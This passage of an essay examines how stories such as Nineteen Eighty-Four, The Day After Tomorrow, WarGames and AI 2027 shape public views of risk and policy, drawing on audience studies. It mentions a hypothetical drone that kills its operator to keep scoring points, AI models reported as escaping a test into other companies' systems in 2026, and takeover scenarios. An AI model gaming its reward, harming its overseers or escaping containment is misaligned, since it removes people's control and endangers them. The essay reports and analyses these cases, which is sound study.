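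The legal scholar Daniel Solove made a more exact version of the argument in *Privacy and Power* (2001). He observed that journalists, politicians, judges and academics often used Big Brother to describe the problem with computer databases, and argued that it was the wrong metaphor. American law tended to treat privacy as secrecy, which someone violates by spying on a person or publishing what they find. A company that compiles a file on a customer may do neither. It gathers addresses, purchases and payments, none of them secret, and sells the file to other firms that use it to make decisions about the customer.

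Solove thought Franz Kafka's *The Trial* described this better. Josef K. is arrested one morning and never learns the charge. A court he can't understand makes decisions about him using papers he can't see. The officials are indifferent to him and don't need to watch him through a screen. People in a database are similarly vulnerable because they have no meaningful say in how others collect and use information about them. A law that covers only the exposure of secrets doesn't address this harm.

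Solove claimed only that the Big Brother metaphor reinforced the law's way of thinking. Orwell can't have caused the law's preoccupation with exposure, which goes back at least to an 1890 article by the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, more than half a century before *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. American lawmakers had also noticed the problem with files by 1970, when Congress gave people the right to learn what was in their credit records and to dispute mistakes.

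Not everyone accepted the replacement. The Daily Princetonian (2001) reported that Edward Felten, a computer scientist, thought neither book was a perfect analogy and worried that mixing literature with technology would confuse the debate. Stanley Corngold, who taught courses on Kafka at Princeton, saw no parallel between online privacy and the incidents in *The Trial*.

Solove and Hartzog (2024) later wrote that most privacy laws have tried to address the powerlessness Kafka described, mainly by giving individuals control over their data. If so, the Big Brother metaphor didn't stop legislators from seeing that danger. But Solove's *Kafka in the Age of AI*, which introduces the essay, says that giving individuals more power isn't the answer to protecting privacy, especially now that companies use AI. Someone who has read about Josef K.'s helplessness might conclude that he needed more control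 over his case, so the better metaphor may have suggested a poor remedy. Like Postman's, these arguments are about how people think, and neither Solove nor Hartzog tested whether a lawmaker who had Kafka in mind would write a different law.

### A film about a new ice age

There are actual measurements for *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). In the film, global warming melts polar ice, and the fresh water stops the ocean current that warms the North Atlantic. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's comments on the film, this happens within days and sets off a few giant storms that cover much of the northern hemisphere. A wave floods Manhattan, tornadoes hit Los Angeles, and a new ice age begins.

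The danger has a basis in science. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, note that assessments by the UN's climate panel suggest the current is unlikely to collapse completely this century, but that concern about it is growing. The speed and the instant freezing are invented, and the film leaves out most of what climate scientists expected, such as decades of slow warming with more heat and drought and the loss of species.

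Scientists disagreed before the film's release about what effect it would have, according to *Cinematic Arguments* (2006), a study of their public comments. Janet Sawin of the Worldwatch Institute feared that viewers would decide the events in the film could never happen and stop worrying about the real problem. The geochemist Michael Molitor expected the film to do more for the issue than anything in his own career. Wallace Broecker, who first identified the link between ocean currents and abrupt changes in climate, called it "wolf-crying science" but admitted that no researcher would turn down the publicity.

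Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, saw the trailers for *The Day After Tomorrow* and decided to study the film's effect on viewers. The National Science Foundation (2004) gave the project $98,000. According to the grant's summary, no one had empirically studied how films influence the public's sense of risk, despite many anecdotes about *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear power station. The project's hypothesis, which was close to the critics' charge, was that the film would shift people's idea of climate change from gradual warming to sudden catastrophe.

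Lowe, Brown and colleagues also questioned filmgoers at cinemas in Norwich, England (*Does tomorrow ever come?*, 2006), and Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz did the same in six German cities (*Double Impact*, 2004).

| | Leiserowitz (US) | Lowe and colleagues (UK) | Reusswig and colleagues (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | National surveys comparing viewers with non-viewers | 301 filmgoers | 1,118 filmgoers |
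| Timing | A week before release, about three weeks after it, and four months later | Just before and just after the film | Just before and just after the film |
| Concern | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of non-viewers | Average rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | "Extremely dangerous" for humanity: 56.1% before, 56.5% after |
| Belief | Viewers more likely to think an ice age or a halt to the current possible | Likelihood of experiencing climate change in one's lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 | Climate change "very probable": 41.8% before, 25.7% after |

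Concern rose or held steady in all three countries. In an article about the American results, Leiserowitz says viewers also became more supportive of climate policy and more willing to say they would change their behaviour. About 10% of Americans saw the film in cinemas, so even if it caused the entire gap of 11 percentage points in concern, it raised concern in the country as a whole by only about one point.

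The film probably didn't cause the entire gap, because people who already cared about the climate had more reason to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political differences, but two people of the same age and party can differ in how much the climate interests them. In Germany, 36% of filmgoers gave interest in the climate as a reason for coming, compared with 35% who said they liked disaster films. In Norwich, only 5% said they were interested in climate or environmental films.

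The British and German researchers avoided this problem by comparing people with their earlier selves, but they had no control group. Answering the same questions twice in an evening can by itself change people's answers. The effect in Norwich was also small. About 61% of people rated their concern about climate change the same before and after the film, while 26% rated it higher afterwards and 12% lower.

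*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), the published American study, also reports that both viewers and non-viewers were more likely to say they were concerned about global warming than to actively worry about it. This may be why Americans expressed a lot of concern in polls but gave the issue low priority, much as they now do with extinction from AI.

### Why belief fell

The German result surprised the researchers, who had expected a dramatic film to make climate change seem more probable. Most of the shift was from "very probable" to "rather probable", and the proportion who thought climate change improbable rose only from about 9% to 11%.

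Seventy-nine percent of viewers said the film exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis, so they weren't rejecting it as nonsense. Reusswig and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they call highly speculative. Germans expected climate change to be slow, distant and warm, but the film showed it as fast, close and cold. Viewers may have taken this to be what climate change meant and become less sure it would happen, so their doubts about the ice age carried over to the whole subject.

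This resembles what Kelsey Piper fears *The Terminator* does to perceptions of AI risk. The doubt seems to have lasted when the researchers reached some of the filmgoers by telephone about four weeks later. Of the 99 who answered the question all three times, 48 gave the highest probability before the film, 30 just after it and 33 on the telephone. The group is small and consists of people willing to take another survey.

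The American viewers, by contrast, were more likely than other people to believe in the film's central events. Both results can be right, because the questions differed. A German who had never heard of an ice age caused by warming might leave the film thinking it somewhat possible and also feeling less certain about climate change in general. Lowe and colleagues conclude that viewers' belief in extreme events fell, but the fall they report is in how likely people thought they were to experience climate change in their lifetimes. After the film, people in Norwich rated sudden change like that on the screen at an average of 4.34 on a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain).

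Some of them said they had trouble telling which parts were true. One complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had more impact if it had made this clear. Others said they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC.

### What happened to gradual warming

One question in the German survey tests almost directly whether the film drew attention away from other dangers. Filmgoers picked the most dangerous consequences of climate change from a list of 11, and could choose more than one. After the film, more of them picked cold waves (up 19.9 percentage points), rising sea levels (up 11.2) and storms (up 3.4). Fewer picked heat, drought, food shortages, pests or the loss of species, none of which the film mentions.

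Critics of narrow stories would predict this pattern, but it has two exceptions. Fewer people picked flooding or environmental refugees, although in the film a wave floods Manhattan and Americans flee to Mexico. The researchers suggest that viewers counted the wave as sea-level rise and didn't think of the fleeing Americans as refugees because they looked nothing like the refugees in the news.

The format of the question may also have caused part of the pattern. The published percentages add up to about three consequences per person both before and after the film. If people felt that three was about the right number, anyone who added cold waves had to leave something else out, perhaps drought, even if drought worried them as much as before. Polls that ask for the most important problem have the same weakness. The most common choice both before and after the film was damage to the ozone layer,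 which climate change doesn't cause, so viewers' understanding was already inaccurate before they saw the film.

People in the Norwich study rated each concern separately, and the film did not displace other concerns. Concern about the climate rose, and so did concern about species loss and radioactive waste, which the film is not about. Changes in concern about poverty, AIDS, terrorism and genetically modified crops were too small to distinguish from chance. Lowe and colleagues think people may see environmental problems as connected, so that alarm about one spreads to others.

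The researchers also invited filmgoers to group discussions a month later, and 11 people came. Most didn't believe the events in the film could ever happen. Others thought them very unlikely and said people should expect gradual or minor change. These participants had clearly not forgotten gradual warming, and for some, the film's exaggeration may even have brought it to mind as the sensible alternative.

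The film does seem to have shifted attention away from human causes. Asked what caused the sudden climate change in the film, 83% of respondents in Norwich chose fresh water flowing into the Atlantic and only 30% chose greenhouse gases, although in the film greenhouse gases melt the ice that supplies the fresh water. In Germany, the share who held humans alone responsible for climate change fell from 48.3% to 43.7%, while the share who blamed both humans and nature rose. Reusswig and colleagues suspect this happened because the film presents nature as the threat and gives little explanation of what caused the disaster.

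Viewers also added things that weren't in the film. It shows no way to limit climate change, and by the time its scientists understand what is happening they are too late. Yet the proportion of Germans who thought humanity could still hold climate change back rose from 45% to 55%. When people gave an example of something they had learned, the most common kind of answer, at 22%, was about reducing emissions or protecting the environment. They must have drawn on what they already knew. One result did suggest a narrower view of danger becoming more personal: the proportion who thought climate change extremely dangerous for Germany rose from 22.4% to 32.4%. (The German report describes this at one point as a fall, but its own figures show a rise.)

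Interest in the subject also grew, at least for a while. Hart and Leiserowitz tracked visits to six websites about global warming and found higher traffic from 10 days before the film's release to 19 days after it. In Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate*, Leiserowitz argues that the film changed American opinion more than Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* did because many more people saw it. But the discussion groups in Norwich reported that the urge to act had faded within a month.

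The film's picture of the danger has lasted longer. According to *From spectacle to disaster scenario* (Alli, Corry and Ivanovic, 2025), climate scientists still use it in teaching, at conferences and in policymaker workshops to illustrate what would happen if the Atlantic current collapsed. Alli and colleagues object that it presents a single disaster that governments meet with emergency measures, whereas a real collapse would be a long breakdown of connected physical and social systems. They propose plot changes that would be just as dramatic. Their essay is a criticism of the film, so it can't show whether officials who attended those workshops planned for the wrong kind of emergency.

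### The president and the teenage hacker

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for unreleased computer games has his computer dial phone numbers until it reaches a machine at the headquarters of America's air defences. Officials have put this machine in charge of launching nuclear missiles because human crews might hesitate. The machine nearly starts a war after the boy begins what he thinks is a game.

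In his 2016 book *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the weekend it opened. At a White House meeting a few days later, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported back a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of the government's telecommunications and computers.

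Few stories can be traced as clearly from a screening to a signed policy as *WarGames*, but the film was not the policy's only cause. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned about the weakness of networked computers in 1967, and some defence officials already wanted stronger rules. Ware also advised the film's writers, so *WarGames* brought a president a warning that experts had been making for years without reaching him.

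In September 1983, members of a House subcommittee watched a clip from the film at a hearing on computer security. One witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of a group of young Milwaukee hackers that had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. The following year, a House report on the first federal law against computer crime called the film's portrayal of automatic dialling realistic.

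After the film, the government addressed spies and dishonest employees as well as bored teenagers, although critics of AI fiction would expect the film to have narrowed policy to the teenagers. Reagan's directive warned that foreign nations were making extensive use of technology to exploit electronic systems, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. The 1984 law covered outsiders who broke in and some people who abused their permission to use a computer.

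The law was also narrow in that it punished intruders but placed no duty on the companies that made or ran insecure computers. The film may have contributed to this, because a story about a clever boy who breaks into a computer makes punishing intruders seem like the remedy. But legislators often respond to a new kind of harm by making it a crime, and in this case they had also heard from a real teenage hacker.

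Officials seem to have paid less attention to the film's other danger, letting a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Reagan's question could have led to a review of automation, but the resulting directive was about keeping intruders out of computer systems. Experts and officials already had proposals for computer security, which may be why that concern became policy. A story's effect on a government may depend as much on whether people already have proposals it could support as on what it shows.

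### A film that may have helped

In *Contagion* (2011), a new virus kills millions of people. Scientists develop a vaccine fairly quickly, but there isn't enough of it, so the authorities draw birthdays in a lottery to decide who gets it first. In February 2021, Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, told the radio station LBC that the film had influenced the country's preparations for COVID-19 vaccines. He had concluded from it that the worst pressure would come after scientists had a vaccine, when people fought over who should get it. So he insisted on ordering enough for every adult and asked early for advice on who should go first.

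This is a first-hand account of a specific story helping someone prepare, but it comes from a politician explaining a success. Hancock said *Contagion* had not been the main source of advice. Britain's vaccine taskforce also had its own good reason to order generously, because nobody knew which vaccines would work. The orders might have been just as large without the film.

Official scenarios can be narrow too. In 2024, the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied on professional risk assessments, but they still treated influenza, a well-studied danger, as representative of all pandemics, and their plans were inadequate for the one that came. A film about a different virus, though just as specific, may have been a useful addition to those plans.

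### Warnings that prevent themselves

The science fiction writer David Brin calls some stories self-preventing prophecies, meaning warnings that alarm people enough to make them stop what the stories predict. His chief example is *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Readers learned from it to recognise and resist the methods of a surveillance state, so the novel may have helped prevent the future it described.

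If Brin is right, nobody can judge a warning just by checking whether it came true. For example, a reader might think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real, the chance of disaster by a certain date is 80% if people ignore the warning and 20% if they heed it. Once that date passes without a disaster, the reader's estimate that the danger was real should fall to about 17% if people ignored the warning, but only to about 44% if they heeded it, because heeding it could have prevented the disaster.

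When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the story's warning may have worked, or the disaster may never have been going to happen. America in 1984 was not Orwell's Oceania, but it had courts, elections and a free press long before Orwell wrote. To tell the two explanations apart, historians need evidence that people acted differently because of the story. *WarGames* is the closest case, since Kaplan could trace a president's question to a directive, but nobody knows which intrusions the directive prevented.

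Brin's idea also doesn't answer Postman's criticism. The Americans whom Postman accused of congratulating themselves may have had good reason to, but a novel could help prevent one kind of tyranny and still leave its readers unprepared for another. The more it helped prevent the first, the more confident they might feel about the second.

### From these cases to AI

Audiences of *The Day After Tomorrow* had already learned about climate change from years of news, and could fall back on that knowledge when the film's ice age contradicted it. Many people, however, saw artificial minds in films decades before they used a chatbot. They may have had no earlier idea of AI that Skynet could contradict. If so, they would compare real AI with the film, as Postman described Americans comparing their country with the one in Orwell's novel. The German results are therefore a better guide to how a new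 film would affect people who now use AI every day than to how *The Terminator* affected people in 1984.

Reagan and Hancock also had someone to ask. Vessey found out within a week whether a stranger could break into military computers, because people who understood those computers already knew. A president who asked today whether an AI model could get out of a test and into other companies' systems would also get a clear answer, since models did so in 2026. But experts would disagree if the president asked whether AI could take control from humanity. Without a settled answer to correct it, the film's version of the danger could have more influence on what the president did next.

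A mistaken picture of the danger also does less damage when the same remedy works for both the danger people fear and the one they overlook. Cutting emissions would reduce the risk of a halted ocean current and limit heat and drought, so it hardly matters which of these frightened a voter. In Germany, the proportion of filmgoers who called effective climate measures expensive but necessary and affordable rose from 62% to 71%, even as their certainty about climate change fell. Better passwords keep out both spies and teenage hackers. Orwell's case is different, because a law that stops the police from reading people's letters doesn't stop a company from selling their shopping records.

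Independent safety standards could cover several of AI's dangers at once. But if *The Terminator* led a voter to support only the campaign against autonomous weapons, that support would do nothing for people denied loans by a biased model.

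## Whether other kinds of story would serve better

Critics who blame *The Terminator* for fixing attention on one danger want stories that are more varied, closer to everyday life, more general in their lessons, or more open about showing only one possibility. They rarely want writers to stop warning about AI.

### Missing stories

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about which stories about AI were common and which were missing. The academics described the common stories as extremes. They said the hopeful ones were too optimistic or treated AI as magic, while the frightening ones showed either a superintelligence taking over or a threat to people's safety and livelihoods. The stories they found missing involved cooking, gardening, care for the elderly, conservation, music, public services and racism.

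Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories distract and mislead the public. Their interviews show that experts believed this, but the researchers didn't question any audiences. The study also predates ChatGPT, and people who now ask a chatbot for recipes don't need fiction to show them that AI can help with cooking. The list mixes neglected harms with neglected uses, and only stories about the harms would fill the gap that worries critics. A story about a machine that waters the lawn wouldn't tell someone who has seen *The Terminator* about any other danger.

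Chubb and colleagues say everyday stories are rare because they are less sensational and so attract less attention and advertising money. The Future of Life Institute has tried to overcome this by sponsoring fiction itself, after years of seeing the Terminator in articles about its work. Scientific American describes the institute's Worldbuilding Competition, in which teams imagine futures with friendly AI, and a scriptwriting contest for television stories about fair uses of the technology. The script that won the first scriptwriting contest, in 2022, is set in a town where AI serves everyone's needs equally until a murder shakes the residents.

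Emilia Javorsky of the institute justifies this work by saying that people must be able to imagine risks to reduce them, and a good future to build it. The contests mostly help people imagine a good future. A story about a well-run town may make disaster seem less inevitable, but it doesn't explain how a superintelligence with only an internet connection could do harm, which the institute says the public misunderstands. The institute is also preparing maps of where different decisions about AI could lead, and these might help writers produce better warnings.

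### Stories of ordinary harm

"Slopworld 2035", a short story posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, shows AI ruining society without becoming cleverer than people. A corporation called Vastum replaces an architecture firm's staff with a chatbot, which a developer uses to design a cheap block of flats. The flats overheat in summer and grow black mould, but the tenants have nowhere else to go. Other industries follow, and people dismiss the experts who object as workers protecting their jobs. In the end, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

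The author lists real trends behind the plot, including a healthcare algorithm that underestimated how ill black patients were, but says the plot itself is very unlikely. The author still thinks it is more likely than the usual takeover scenarios, because it requires only mediocre AI and people who trust it too much. Even a friendly and obedient AI could cause this disaster by doing its job badly.

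The story covers harms that *The Terminator* leaves out, but it is just as narrow. It follows one corporation along one route to collapse and ends with a machine starting a nuclear war, as Skynet does. Its warning signs are failures such as mould, blackouts and plane crashes. A reader who watched for those could miss harm from AI that works well, such as a surveillance system that recognises everybody correctly. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document for British officials, notes that AI systems already surpass experts in certain fields.

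True stories can be narrow too. In August 2025, the press reported on the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and the resulting lawsuit over his conversations with ChatGPT. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at about the same time. Such a story may lead to better protection for children who confide in chatbots, but it doesn't draw attention to biased loan decisions.

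Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, although they believe the danger of extinction is real. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with events unlike anything in their own lives. They hope that anger about nearby harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

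To test this, in October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst.

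This method ranks messages against one another, so a theme can come last even if it would persuade many people on its own. The researchers also measured what people said would move them, and didn't check whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can make a whole theme look weak. This happened to mental health. When the researchers excluded a message about AI as a therapist, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people picked its remaining messages as best about as often as worst.

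The focus groups also gave campaigners a reason to hesitate before emphasizing job losses. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they often thought retraining was their own responsibility and seldom connected the threat to politics.

The evidence that warnings of extinction have failed is mixed. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong, cites surveys by the Seismic Foundation in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the same foundation, describe such concern in their paper as steady at around 60%. Quinnipiac's 2026 poll on human survival doesn't suggest that people have stopped listening to these warnings.

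A story about an unusual danger may still hold people's attention as long as it has a person in it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study led by Tabi Ward, had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons designed with AI. One version of each story described a single victim and the other gave statistics.

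Concern rose after every story, though some of the increase could come from readers answering the same questions twice. The versions with a single victim raised concern slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one that described a hypothetical future instead of drawing on the news.

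### Making the reader the main character

In the experiments for *The As-If Machine*, participants answered questions about themselves, and an AI system used the answers to write the opening of a story about their lives. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases.

In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the personal story described cuts to science funding that left the participant waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. In the second, with 894, it described a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. For comparison, some people read a story by an expert, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much further, in standard deviations, the personal stories moved people than each alternative.

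| | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closer than after the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closer than after unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Supported policy more than after the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Supported policy more than after unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The effect on how close the risk felt was almost the same in both experiments, but the effect on policy attitudes differed. The 0.10 could easily be due to chance, and the 0.16 is barely statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. Participants who knew little about science funding did change their attitudes, by 0.32 compared with the expert's story, while those who knew more hardly changed.

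The expert's story in the first experiment also had a different subject, a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, and that difference may explain some of the gap between it and the personal stories.

Neither experiment was about the dangers of AI. If the researchers' explanation is right, a personal story would do little to change opinions about a familiar danger, such as job losses, but more to change opinions about an unfamiliar one, such as biased software.

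Details in the stories both helped and hurt. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in participants' comments on what worked and in their comments on what didn't. Some participants in the satellite experiment doubted the whole event, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable."

The personal angle narrowed attention in its own way. About 13% of the substantive complaints in the first experiment came from people who had focused on their own predicament and thought less about science funding as a public question. Similarly, someone who imagines a scammer cloning their daughter's voice may agree on a family password but never think about what the law should require of companies that sell voice-cloning software.

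### Fables

A fable could teach a pattern that readers can recognise elsewhere, without tying the warning to particular events. In 2023, a fiction writer on LessWrong asked for AI fables short enough to tell around a fire. The writer thought fiction could give people an intuition that a plain statement of the facts wouldn't, and wanted to help them reach their own conclusions.

One reader replied with a scene from a serialised novel. A woman asks a genie for a tasty sausage, and it arrives through her head. She words her next wishes more carefully, but falling sausages crush whole cities. She succeeds only when she tells the genie to work out what she would approve of if she understood all the consequences.

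The lesson of genie stories is that a powerful servant may do what people ask without doing what they want. This applies to many machines that look nothing like a genie. In Paul Christiano's account of gradual failure, for example, a police AI could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.

But a fable also focuses on one danger. Another contributor to the discussion argued that genie stories date from a time when programmers might have expected to choose an AI's goals. With deep learning, they said, nobody knows how to make a superintelligence want any particular thing, so the wording of the wish doesn't matter. Someone else replied that people may yet learn how to give an AI a particular goal. If the first contributor is right, readers of genie stories learn to worry about careless instructions when they should worry about goals that nobody chose.

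People can also mistake a fable for a report. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. It killed its operator because he sometimes forbade an attack. After being penalised for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. Hamilton later explained that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story illustrates a real problem in training AI, but people who thought it was a test result wrongly treated it as evidence.

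### One path among many

Two detailed scenarios from 2025 were written by people who fear catastrophe and tell readers that events could go differently. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027*. In it, AI takes over coding completely in early 2027 and is rapidly improving itself by the end of that year. With a Chinese rival two months behind, an American company must decide whether to keep using a system it can't be sure is safe. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project AI 2027* describes one ending as an AI takeover and the other as "utopia (sort of)".

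In the introduction to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project says that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and that it wanted to be concrete even though this meant showing only one possible future. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* adds that working out the details of a scenario exposes weak plans. In a later scenario, the group had the United States and China agree to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. It wrote in an earlier programme to develop that technology, and changed its own policy priorities as a result.

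Details also let people check a forecast point by point, which they couldn't do with a warning that AI will be dangerous one day. Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario in 2021, covering the years to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the new scenario, judges the old one remarkably accurate but also lists its mistakes. Kokotajlo expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it had done so by late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that hadn't happened by the time Alexander wrote.

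The date in the title is misleading. Before publication, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the period of rapid self-improvement had moved to 2028, and others on the team expected it later. Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. The team kept 2027 because changing it would have been annoying and because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year.

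The AI Futures Project admits that each of its scenarios has to pick one path, a limit Yudkowsky also saw in novels. Readers may also argue over details that don't matter, and writers may grow too confident in a future they have worked out in detail. To encourage alternatives, the group offers $2,500 on its *About Us* page for a good rival scenario. It has also run more than 30 role-playing exercises that start from the same situation and end differently. The two published endings vary less than the outcomes of these exercises. One reader objected that both endings assume one or two dominant AI systems, when many competing ones seem more likely.

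JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in a 2025 interview that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned in 2007 against treating fiction as evidence, used a detailed story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares. The middle third of the book follows an AI called Sable through a global pandemic to human extinction. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II* says that the story isn't a prediction, and that imagining a future concretely is useful as long as nobody fixates on one version. *Why did you pick this setup?*, from the same supplement, says that the particular path the story takes is arbitrary and that the book's case rests on the arguments in its first part.

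In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer stories instead of evidence. They point to a central chapter that spends about 800 words on a conversation between aliens and over 1,400 on an invented AI company, but cites almost no research on how real models behave. The three have a stake in the argument because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world.

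A commenter replied that logical arguments count too, since some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is far more capable. This is a reasonable defence of the book's arguments, but the story about Sable gives readers no reason to be more convinced by them, because their soundness doesn't depend on the story.

No one has measured how the Sable story affects readers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closest, with a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion about the book at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. No self-described expert raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. The audience chose to attend and heard arguments from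 two sides, so the story may not have caused the change.

Labelling a scenario as one path among many is honest, but it may do little to widen readers' attention. A similar warning in the instructions had little effect on the students in the fault tree experiment. Showing readers a second and third scenario should work better, because it makes the other possibilities explicit.

The Government Office for Science did this with five scenarios. For the original version, its experts chose five important uncertainties, such as how fast AI would improve and how far countries would cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and voted for the five most diverse and informative. In the 2026 update, the scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and security measures contain most harms, to "Take-Off",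 in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

Officials can test a policy against all five futures, and a plan that works only in "Slow Burn" will look fragile. But the document gives no probabilities. If Fox and Clemen are right that people start from equal probabilities, an official may give each future about a 20% chance without any reason to. The set is also meant for policy workshops, and far fewer people will read it than have seen *The Terminator*.

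### Detail against coverage

A specific warning is easier to remember and check than a general one, but it covers fewer risks. "AI could be dangerous" covers almost every risk but doesn't help a voter decide which law to support or an engineer decide what to test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would cause 100 harms if nobody acted, and that people would prevent 10% of them without any warning. A vague warning raises this to 12%. A specific story raises it to 50% for harms that happen the way it shows. For all other harms, the figure either stays at 10% or falls to 5% because the story makes people overlook them. The table shows how many harms people would prevent.

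| | Story's route accounts for 20 harms | Story's route accounts for 5 harms |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | 10 |
| Vague warning | 12 | 12 |
| Specific story, other harms unaffected | 18 | 12 |
| Specific story, other harms overlooked | 14 | about 7 |

A story about one specific way AI could cause harm does more good than a vague warning if that kind of harm is common, even when the story makes people neglect every other risk. If that kind of harm is rare and the neglect is the same, people would have been better off without the story. Experts disagree about how much of the danger comes from each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines give some reason to think the neglect is small, at least in how concerned people are about other risks.

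Some stories partly avoid the problem by combining specific events with signs that apply widely. The flats in "Slopworld 2035" are in a single building, but the machine's work is cheap, so nobody checks it, and a reader could look for the same thing in a hospital or a missile-warning centre. The signs in Forster's "The Machine Stops", worsening service and lost skills, are just as general, but they don't cover the AI models that broke into other companies' computers in 2026. Those models weren't wearing out, and their makers hadn't forgotten how they were built.
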